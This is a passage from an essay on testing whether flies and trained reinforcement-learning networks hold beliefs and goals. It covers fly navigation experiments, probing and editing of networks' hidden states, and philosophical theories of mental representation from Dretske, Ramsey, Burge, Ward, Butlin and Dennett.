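where v is an arrow of length 1 in the direction the fly is walking, and m is the stored arrow. After many entries in one direction, m settles at a length of about 1.6. If later entries come at right angles to that direction, the old part of m shrinks to 53% of its length after two entries and to 38% after three, while the new part grows to 47% and then 62%. The stored direction is therefore closer to the new one from the third entry onwards. Real flies seemed to change even faster than this.

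Brain interventions link this memory to the same circuit. Silencing the EPG cells of 12 flies with light while the corridor kept jumping away made them return less often, and many wandered off upwind. The same light did not affect six control flies. Silencing FC2 cells also impaired the returns. In recordings from six flies, the FC2 bump matched the fly's heading inside the odour and just after the fly left it. The bump then began to point towards the edge several seconds before the fly turned that way. The fly was in clean air throughout, so no new smell could have caused the change.

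### A remembered direction without a remembered place

Siliciano and colleagues conclude that the flies appear to store the direction of the edge but not its distance. If a fly has stored the edge's position and is 60 mm away when the corridor vanishes, it should walk about 60 mm and then search, as the estimator on the line searches around 14. The real flies kept going, which fits their having stored only a direction, since they would then have no reason to stop there. A fly that knew the distance might also keep going if it found no odour and assumed that the plume had moved farther away, but it should then slow down or turn more as it crossed the old edge. The flies did not linger near their last encounters, which counts against this explanation, though not decisively.

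The task may explain why distance is missing. The edge of a corridor is a long line, so the direction straight towards it is the same from every point on one side. But if an ant 50 mm south of its nest walks 50 mm east, the direction to the nest changes by 45°, and the ant has to allow for its own steps to get home. Siliciano's flies never needed to do that, so flies may be able to store more than they did in this task.

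Freely walking flies seem able to store a distance as well as a direction. The rewarded flies that Titova and colleagues moved on a sliding sheet headed on average towards the shifted reward site in the first five seconds, and they concentrated their walking around it. Titova and colleagues also warn that fixing a fly in place may impair its navigation, and it is not known whether a tethered fly can do the same. The difference between the two studies could therefore come from the tether as well as the task.

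The same brain region could in principle hold both kinds of memory. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019) show in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation* that a model of this region needs only small additions to store the distance and direction of several feeding places and to take new shortcuts between them.

The plume memory therefore falls between signal tracking with memory and a target estimate. By a strict definition it is still signal tracking with memory, since it stores a direction but not a location. Yet it does more than the memory agent's habit of continuing in the same direction. The stored direction is fixed relative to the outside world, so the fly can work out which way to turn from any heading. The memory can also be wrong, and it guides the fly for minutes after the cue has gone. However, it is not updated to account for the fly's own movement.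 In the fitted rule, m changes only when the fly crosses the edge, so it is the same whether the fly has since walked 20 mm or 200 mm away.

### A direction kept overnight

Flies can remember a direction for much longer than two minutes. In *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks*, Weisman, Mohren and colleagues (2025) kept tethered flies walking in front of a bar for a week or more, feeding them drops of sugar. Many flies held one overall direction for days and corrected for 90° jumps of the bar.

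In one experiment with 29 flies, the researchers switched the bar off for 12 hours on some nights. Without the bar, the flies walked in circles and made almost no progress. When the bar came back in the morning, they resumed their old direction, differing from the day before by 28.6° on average. After nights with the bar on, the average difference was 23.9°. Random directions would differ by 90° on average.

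During the dark hours the flies had a goal direction but could not steer by it, because without the bar they could not correct their heading. An observer who saw only those hours would have concluded that they had no goal direction. An occlusion test can mislead in the same way if it hides the target and also removes whatever the agent uses to stay on course. Siliciano and colleagues avoided this by leaving the wind on when they removed the odour.

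The overnight result doesn't prove that the flies remembered a choice. Weisman and colleagues suggest that chance events in development may give each fly a built-in preference for one direction. Such a preference would resemble a network's fixed weights and would reappear whenever the bar returned. The researchers also don't know whether EPG cells are involved, because they have not yet managed to silence the cells for long enough.

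### Repeating the tests on a trained network

An experimenter could repeat all the main fly tests on a recurrent network trained to follow odour corridors at random tilts. Removing the corridor while the agent is outside it would show whether the agent keeps a direction. The plume-tracking networks of Singh and colleagues would probably fail without new training, because most of their memory is too short. The experimenter could add episodes with a single small source that sometimes stops emitting odour. An agent can find such a source reliably only if it accounts for its own movements, so these episodes would reward storing the source's location.

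An experimenter could easily copy the cue jump by rotating the network's wind readings by 90° for two seconds, and then look for one part of the hidden state that moves with the readings and another that stays. They would not need to select 7% of trials, because they could save the network's state just before the jump and run it from there both with and without the jump. The run without the jump would show where the agent had been heading.

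To copy the laser experiment, the experimenter would set the suspected goal direction to two different values, after predicting the angle between the resulting courses. Edits of the same size elsewhere in the hidden state would serve as controls. Silencing would be more thorough than in the fly, because the experimenter could neutralise every unit involved instead of only 10 out of 24.

Memory is also easier to locate in a neural network than in a fly. A fly can store a direction in the strengths of its connections, where recordings of activity would miss it. A standard recurrent network's weights stay fixed after training, so a complete record of its hidden state includes any direction it stores afterwards, although the experimenter still has to find it there.

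A goal signal is harder to find in a trained network than in the fly. FC2 cells are a recognisable type that researchers can label in one fly after another, and the wiring map suggested what the steering cells do before anyone tested them. Two networks trained from different random starts may not have matching units, so the experimenter has to search each one separately. A large enough search may turn up a signal that fits by chance. Choosing the signal on one set of episodes and testing it on another guards against this.

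The fly's circuit also makes artificial activity look more natural. When Mussells Pires and colleagues stimulated one part of the fan-shaped body, FC2 activity fell elsewhere, leaving a pattern closer to a single normal bump. A trained network may lack this mechanism, so an edit that adds a second goal direction could leave both directions represented at once, a combination the network never produces by itself.

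Finally, the same FC2 cells indicate a direction relative to a bar in one experiment and the direction of an odour's edge in another, so their activity is unlikely to be just a processed copy of one cue. Such a copy remains a good explanation of the cheese channels in the maze network. A network trained with a single cue can't provide this kind of evidence, but an experimenter could train a network to hold a course by a visual landmark in some episodes and to follow odour in others, then check whether editing the same internal state redirects it in both.

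## When the results would justify talk of beliefs and goals

The experiments can show that an internal state carries information about a target, outlasts the cue and controls what an agent does. Whether such a state counts as a belief or a goal depends on what a representation is, which philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what makes it a representation of one particular thing. People who agree on the first question can still disagree about whether an odour-following agent represents the source or only the gradient.

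### Information, function and error

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin, 2022) sets out the three conditions of the philosopher Fred Dretske's information-based account of belief. An internal state must correlate with some feature of the surroundings, the system must learn to produce a certain behaviour in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. For example, a bird may learn to eat red pellets. Its visual system enters a certain state when red pellets are in view, pecking in that state brings tasty food, and the food strengthens the link between the state and pecking. On Dretske's account, the bird then believes there are red pellets in front of it.

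In a trained network, a probe can establish the correlation, and an edit can show that behaviour depends on the state. Neither tests the third condition, which concerns why the link formed during training. An experimenter could test that by training new copies in mazes where the picture of the cheese appears at random, regardless of the reward. If the link no longer forms, the correlation probably explains why it formed in the original.

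Dennett asked why learning should matter, when evolution or a designer could set up the same link. Part of Butlin's answer is that thermostats and plants would qualify if learning were not required. The scarlet gilia, for example, changes the colour of its flowers at the height of summer, so something inside it must correlate with the season and cause the change.

The third condition also allows for error. If training recruited a state because it indicated cheese, then indicating cheese is its function, and it fails at this when a false cue sets it off. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau similarly derive functions from evolution. Papineau thinks a state represents whatever it helped the animal's ancestors to track when it improved their chances of survival, while Millikan thinks it represents what must be true for the parts of the animal that use the state to do their jobs. L'Hôte (2009) considers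 the ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories. Nicholas Shea extends the idea to learning from feedback, so a trained network's states can have functions too. Shea would be especially interested in an agent that keeps achieving the same outcome when conditions vary, because he thinks this is what representations help to explain.

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, finds a tension in Dretske's account. Dretske at first required a perfect correlation during learning, so that the probability of the thing indicated, F, given the state, N, was

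P(F | N) = 1

Requiring a perfect correlation during learning helps to settle what the state is about, but it rules out the mistakes that animals often make while learning. If a weaker correlation is enough, the state correlates with too many things. A state that makes a bird snap at a fly may correlate to different degrees with houseflies, flies, prey, and small dark moving specks.

In the simulated maze, the picture of the cheese was always on the rewarded square during the cheese network's training. Even the strict version therefore can't show whether the cheese-tracking channels represent the picture or the square.

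Probes have the same problem. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp*, a dialogue about interpretability research, argues that most of this research doesn't address misrepresentation. Suppose a probe reads the cheese's square correctly in 90% of pictures. That figure doesn't show whether, in the other 10%, the network has the wrong square, the probe is misreading the network, or the activity is about something else, such as yellow patches.

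### The disguised horse

Buckner's *The Semantic Problem(s) with Research on Animal Mind-Reading* illustrates the general problem with a cow. People recognise cows by their looks, their mooing and the smell of manure. If someone puts a horse of the right shape in a cow costume, plays moos from a hidden loudspeaker and adds the smell, everyone will take it for a cow. They are still thinking about cows, but they are wrong about this animal. Their mistake doesn't show that people only think about how cows look, sound and smell.

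Philosophers call this the problem of distal content, because it concerns how a state can be about a distant object when only nearby evidence affects it. A false odour source would fool even an agent that has a state about the source, much as a disguised horse would fool a person who can think about cows. The agent's state will always correlate better with the gradient than with the source, since the source can affect the agent only through the gradient. A spoof reveals this difference, but anyone who thinks that people have thoughts about cows already accepts that a state can be about an object despite such a difference.

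More elaborate experiments have the same problem. Buckner discusses a proposed test of whether chimpanzees know how things look to others. A subordinate chimpanzee learns that a dominant one takes yellow bananas but ignores orange fakes. It learns separately that a red screen makes yellow objects look orange. If it then takes a real banana from behind the red screen, it seems to know that the banana looks orange to its rival. But it may only have grouped "yellow thing behind a red screen" with "orange thing in the open", as situations that seem to offer the same opportunities for action. A sceptic can always describe the evidence in enough detail to claim that a state is about that evidence, rather than about what it is evidence for.

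Buckner's solution is to look at how the state changes as the agent learns. This develops an idea that Dretske published in 1986 and later abandoned. Suppose the agent can detect its mistakes and starts using new cues to avoid them. If it picks up these cues because they all indicate the source, then the state is about the source. The agent doesn't have to be able to learn every possible cue or become perfectly reliable.

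On the numbered line, the experimenter could make the target hum as well as smell, then add false smells so that the estimator has to learn to use the hum. The hum would stay on throughout this learning. The experimenter would then cut both signals at position 8. An agent that had only learned to follow the hum would wander, since it has never practised searching after losing the hum. If the agent instead searches around 14, the hum has come to set the same estimate as the smell did.

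What the agent needs also matters. Buckner argues that a chimpanzee needs to know where a rival is looking only as evidence of what the rival sees. Weight is different, he argues, because the effort of lifting a stone matters to chimpanzees for its own sake. They choose suitable stones for cracking nuts, but this method can't easily show that they represent weight as well as effort.

In a trained agent, the reward largely determines what the agent needs. Tovey and colleagues rewarded their swimmers for rising readings, so climbing the gradient was valuable in itself. Alonso and Kirkegaard rewarded their simulated cells for reaching the source quickly, so the readings were useful only as evidence of where to go. This makes a better case that the cells have an internal state that represents the source, even if both agents would respond to a false source in the same way.

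Buckner's later theory requires the agent itself to detect errors. On this theory, a state is about whatever the agent tends to track better as it learns from failed predictions. A memoryless policy with fixed weights can't learn, so its states would have no content of this kind, though Buckner allows for simpler kinds of content. The states of a recurrent policy might have it if the policy could discover during an episode that a cue had become unreliable.

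### Detectors, absent targets and constancy

Ramsey (2007), in *The receptor notion and its problems*, argues that a state isn't a representation just because it reliably responds to something. This objection applies before any question about what the state represents. *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (Ward, 2026) recounts one of Ramsey's examples, the immune system, which reliably reacts to infections although nobody concludes that its function is to represent them. Ramsey compares such states to relay switches.

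Redirecting an agent by editing a state does not answer this objection. Touching a doorbell's two wires together makes it ring, but the current in the wires doesn't represent a visitor. On Ramsey's view, the cheese-tracking channels may well be relays, even if a false mark reliably attracts the mouse.

Ramsey accepts states as representations when a system uses them as stand-ins to work something out, as a person uses a map to plan a journey. The path channels in the Sokoban network are a good candidate because, before any box moves, the network extends routes across an internal copy of the board and drops those that hit walls. The estimator on the line is a simpler candidate, because its stored distance changes as the real distance does.

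Some philosophers think Ramsey asks for too much, and others think he asks for too little. Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* argues that many detectors are genuine representations, because treating them that way helps to explain behaviour and because they can misrepresent. Morgan accepts that map-like states may be representations but points out that they also occur in plants, so they are not distinctively mental. If Morgan is right, even the Sokoban result is not enough to show that a network has beliefs.

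A different requirement, associated with John Haugeland, is that a representation must be able to occur when the thing it represents is absent. Spoofing a cue tests this only weakly, because the cue is still present and a simple detector would respond to it as well as a map would. Clark and Toribio (1994), in *Doing without representing?*, called problems that involve absent or abstract targets "representation-hungry".

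Occlusion experiments provide the evidence that matters most for this account because they remove the cue, but they do not show what the agent represents. The memory agent passes by following a stored direction after the signal has gone, yet it represents a direction rather than a place. Displacing the agent is still necessary to tell which of these an agent represents.

Tyler Burge distinguishes sensing from perceiving. As Ward explains, sensing reflects only what is happening at an animal's receptors, while perceiving involves constancy, the ability to represent a thing as the same even when it stimulates the receptors very differently. For example, people see a friend walking away as staying the same size, although the friend's image on the eye shrinks.

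The original estimator lacks one kind of constancy. Suppose the experimenter doubles the strength of the source, so that the signal is 200 at position 14 and drops by 10 with each step. At position 8 the agent reads 140 instead of 70, computes a distance of (100 − 140) / 5 = −8, and heads the wrong way. A better estimator would use the latest reading, r, and its rise over the last step towards the source, Δr. With both sources the signal reaches zero 20 steps away, so

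d = 20 − r / Δr

This gives 20 − 70/5 = 6 for the weak source and 20 − 140/10 = 6 for the strong one. An agent that enters and acts on the same internal state in both cases shows the kind of constancy that interests Burge.

This agent needs only its last two readings, so it could perceive the distance in Burge's sense and still be lost as soon as the signal stopped. Constancy and memory are separate abilities, so an experimenter has to test for each. Burge does not offer constancy as a strict definition of perception, and he accepts borderline cases.

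### States that direct action

These accounts mainly concern states about how things are, so they suit beliefs better than goals. Ward asks when a state that directs action counts as a representation. The heart's contractions reliably distribute oxygen round the body, but it would be odd to call them an instruction to do so. Ward proposes that a state that directs action is a representation only if it can bring about the same outcome through different behaviours. For example, someone who intends to get the last ingredient for dinner may go to a shop, ask a neighbour or look in the garden, depending on the circumstances. Small changes in the state should also produce correspondingly small changes in the outcome.

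The fly's FC2 cells fit this standard well. The same FC2 activity leads to a left or right turn, depending on which way the fly is facing, and either turn brings it to the same heading. Moving the activity with a laser also changed the heading by about the predicted angle. In the maze network, channel 121 looks more like a trigger, since high activity there nearly always goes with a move up.

Meeting Ward's condition doesn't separate a goal state from a target estimate. Editing an activation in channel 55 makes the mouse head towards one part of the maze by whatever moves the walls allow, so the edited activation seems to meet the condition even if it only marks where the cheese is. Ward accepts that one state can both describe the world and direct action. Telling a goal state from a target estimate still requires a test with two targets that swap places.

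Ward also considers the objection that almost anything can count as "different behaviours". A heart can beat 80 or 90 times a minute, and if these count as different behaviours, the heart might qualify after all. One reply is to count only differences that matter to the explanation, and another is to count only those that matter to the part of the system that uses the state. Ward sees difficulties with both. The objection has less force for the maze network, whose designers gave it a fixed list of five moves.

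### Goals and preferences in reinforcement learning

Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too weak to define an agent. AlexNet, a network that sorts pictures into categories, learns to answer "panda" when its internal activity correlates with pictures of pandas, and it learns this because of the correlation. It meets all three conditions but doesn't pursue any goal. Its training compares each answer with the correct one, and the answers don't affect which picture comes next. Butlin proposes that a system has a goal only if learning favoured its actions for what they contributed over a whole episode.

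The learning rule in one common method, Q-learning, shows how this happens. After each action, the system adjusts its estimate of the action's value, Q(s, a), in proportion to

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the immediate reward, γ is the weight given to later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation. Suppose all values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and each adjustment is a tenth of the result. An agent goes through a doorway, then takes food worth 10. The value of taking the food rises to 1, while the value of the doorway stays at 0. On the second visit, the doorway again brings no reward, but it leads to an action now worth 1. Its value therefore rises by 0.1 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.09, and the agent comes to choose the doorway because of what it leads to.

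On Butlin's view, a goal comes from a system's training history and needs no separate internal state. The cheese network still has a goal now that its weights are fixed. A second network that learned by copying the first one's moves would not have one, even if it always moved the same way. Tests on the two finished networks could not settle which has a goal in this sense, but their training records could.

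Training history can also leave open what the goal is. Langosco and colleagues trained a network with the cheese always in the corner, so every successful route led to both the cheese and the corner, and the training record doesn't favour either as the goal. Butlin adds that his account isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit, which is the purpose of devaluation tests.

In *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) look for goals inside the learner, in its value estimates, which represent the total reward it can expect, and its forward models, which represent the situations its actions may lead to. These rewards and situations lie in the future, so they cannot have caused the states that represent them, whereas a detector's state is caused by what it detects. Rusanen and colleagues argue that such states succeed by increasing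 reward, whether or not they describe the world correctly.

This warning is useful for anyone using probes, since training may produce any internal code that helps an agent succeed, including one in which the target's coordinates are hard to find. But value estimates can still be accurate or inaccurate. If an agent expects a reward of 5 and gets 3 on average, its estimate is too high by 2, and the learning rule above corrects this kind of error. A value estimate is also not enough to count as a goal state, because an agent could expect a reward of 8 whether it is seeking the cheese or the gem.

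Spurrett argues in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds* that preferences could have evolved before anything like beliefs. He uses "preference" to mean a state that ranks the available actions, given what the animal currently detects. Model-free learning shows that an agent can rank actions usefully without any model of its surroundings. The agent with a table of four numbers, for example, ranks continuing above reversing whenever the concentration has risen. It therefore has a preference in Spurrett's sense, but for a move rather than for the source.

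On Spurrett's account, which he takes from Kim Sterelny, a belief-like state draws on several cues and can guide several responses. A cockroach, by contrast, runs when wind-sensitive hairs at its rear detect a gust of air, which is a single response to a single cue. To look for a belief-like state, an experimenter could check whether the state that guides an agent towards food responds to both smell and sound, and whether the same state guides the agent away once the food has become harmful. Spurrett cautions that designers often solve part of the problem for an artificial learner, for instance by giving a chess program the exact position of every piece.

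### Doing without inner representations

According to Dennett's *intentional stance*, a system has beliefs and desires if people can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent that has them. This does not require finding a particular kind of internal state. The cheese network might qualify to some extent, since people can predict many of its routes by assuming that it wants the cheese and knows where it is.

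One objection to Dennett's intentional stance is that a machine with a long enough list of stored reactions would also count as having beliefs and goals. A more practical problem is that the stance permits several descriptions until an experiment separates the cue from the target. "It wants the food and believes it is at 14" and "it wants the smell to get stronger" predict the same approach while the smell is present. Their predictions differ once the smell is removed, and Dennett can accept the result of that test because it concerns behaviour.

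The remaining disagreement is about two agents that behave alike in every situation but differ internally. Under the intentional stance they have the same beliefs, but someone who requires an inner representation may attribute beliefs to only one of them. A researcher who wants to predict the effects of editing a network's activity has good reason to care about this internal difference.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin deny that skilled action depends on representations. Rusanen and colleagues quote their example of a person chasing and catching a swirling leaf, which Hutto and Myin think involves no representation of the leaf. Their view fits memoryless chemical-followers well. In the online discussion *Radicalizing Enactivism?*, Gualtiero Piccinini grants for the sake of argument that some simple robots have cognitive abilities without representations, but he replies that this shows little about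 the central cases of cognition.

Behavior directed at targets the agent can't currently sense is harder for Hutto and Myin's side to explain. Facchin (2026), in *Defusing the representation-hungry challenge*, acknowledges that earlier anti-representational answers have failed to convince opponents, and tries to defuse the challenge instead of meeting it directly.

A sceptic can also accept that the internal states exist but decline to call them representations. According to a review by Sprevak, Ramsey thinks that scientists could redescribe most supposed representations as relays or dispositions and carry on much as before. The estimator's walk to 23 tests this suggestion. A disposition to take six more steps to the right would explain that walk, but not why the agent returns to 14 when it senses the displacement. The sceptic can add another disposition for each such case, but the hypothesis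 that the agent stores a distance to the target and updates it for the movements it senses explains them all.

### Three imagined policies

Suppose reinforcement learning has trained three policies on the line, rewarding each for reaching its target, and their weights are now fixed. The tracker compares its last two readings of the food's smell. The estimator stores the food's position, updates it as the agent moves, and always seeks food. The *switcher* stores the positions of both food and water and has another state that determines which it seeks. An experimenter can change that state without altering either stored position, or change a stored position without altering which target the agent seeks.

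| Requirement | Tracker | Estimator | Switcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training recruited a state for what it indicates (Dretske) | Yes, a rising smell or perhaps food ahead | Yes, the food's position | Yes, both positions |
| A state guides action while the cue is absent (Haugeland) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A state serves as a stand-in and not just a detector (Ramsey) | No | Yes | Yes |
| A state stays the same when the readings differ (Burge) | Probably not in the relevant sense | Yes, if it allows for the source's strength | Yes, on the same condition |
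| A goal state can produce one outcome through different behaviours (Ward) | No | No separate goal state | Yes |
| Learning favoured actions for what they led to (Butlin) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beliefs and desires predict behaviour (Dennett) | While the smell lasts | Yes | Yes |

The tracker enters the same state whether its reading rises from 40 to 45 or from 80 to 85. Burge would probably call this sensing, despite its resemblance to constancy, because the state may register only that the stimulation has increased.

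The accounts agree most about the estimator's beliefs. The estimator stores a position that guides it without the cue, changes as it moves and can be wrong, so Dretske, Haugeland and Ramsey would all have reason to call that stored position a representation of where the food is. They disagree about whether the tracker has a representation or only a relay, which depends on whether being recruited to indicate something is enough to make a state a representation.

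Butlin and Ward differ more sharply on goals. For Butlin, all three policies have goals, because training selected their actions for their effects. By Ward's standard, only the switcher has an internal state that represents a goal. The estimator pursues food because of its fixed weights, so a researcher who says that it "wants" food should make clear that this refers to its training or behaviour, not to a state that an experimenter could switch.

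The switcher is the only one of the three with separate candidates for a belief and a desire. But it may not satisfy Heyes and Dickinson, who also require a belief about what the agent's actions cause. If water started to retreat at twice the agent's speed, the switcher might represent the water's location exactly, keep seeking it, and never learn to walk away from it.

### Consciousness

None of these results bears directly on consciousness. The accounts concern what a state indicates, how it arose and what it does, and a state can meet such conditions whether or not the agent experiences anything. The estimator on the line can pass the occlusion and displacement tests with little more than a stored number and subtraction. Spurrett points out that belief-like states and preferences need not be open to introspection. Some theories of consciousness require certain kinds of representation,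 so finding one could be indirectly relevant to them. But these theories generally also require something else, such as making the information available to many other processes at once, which the experiments on cues and targets were not designed to test.
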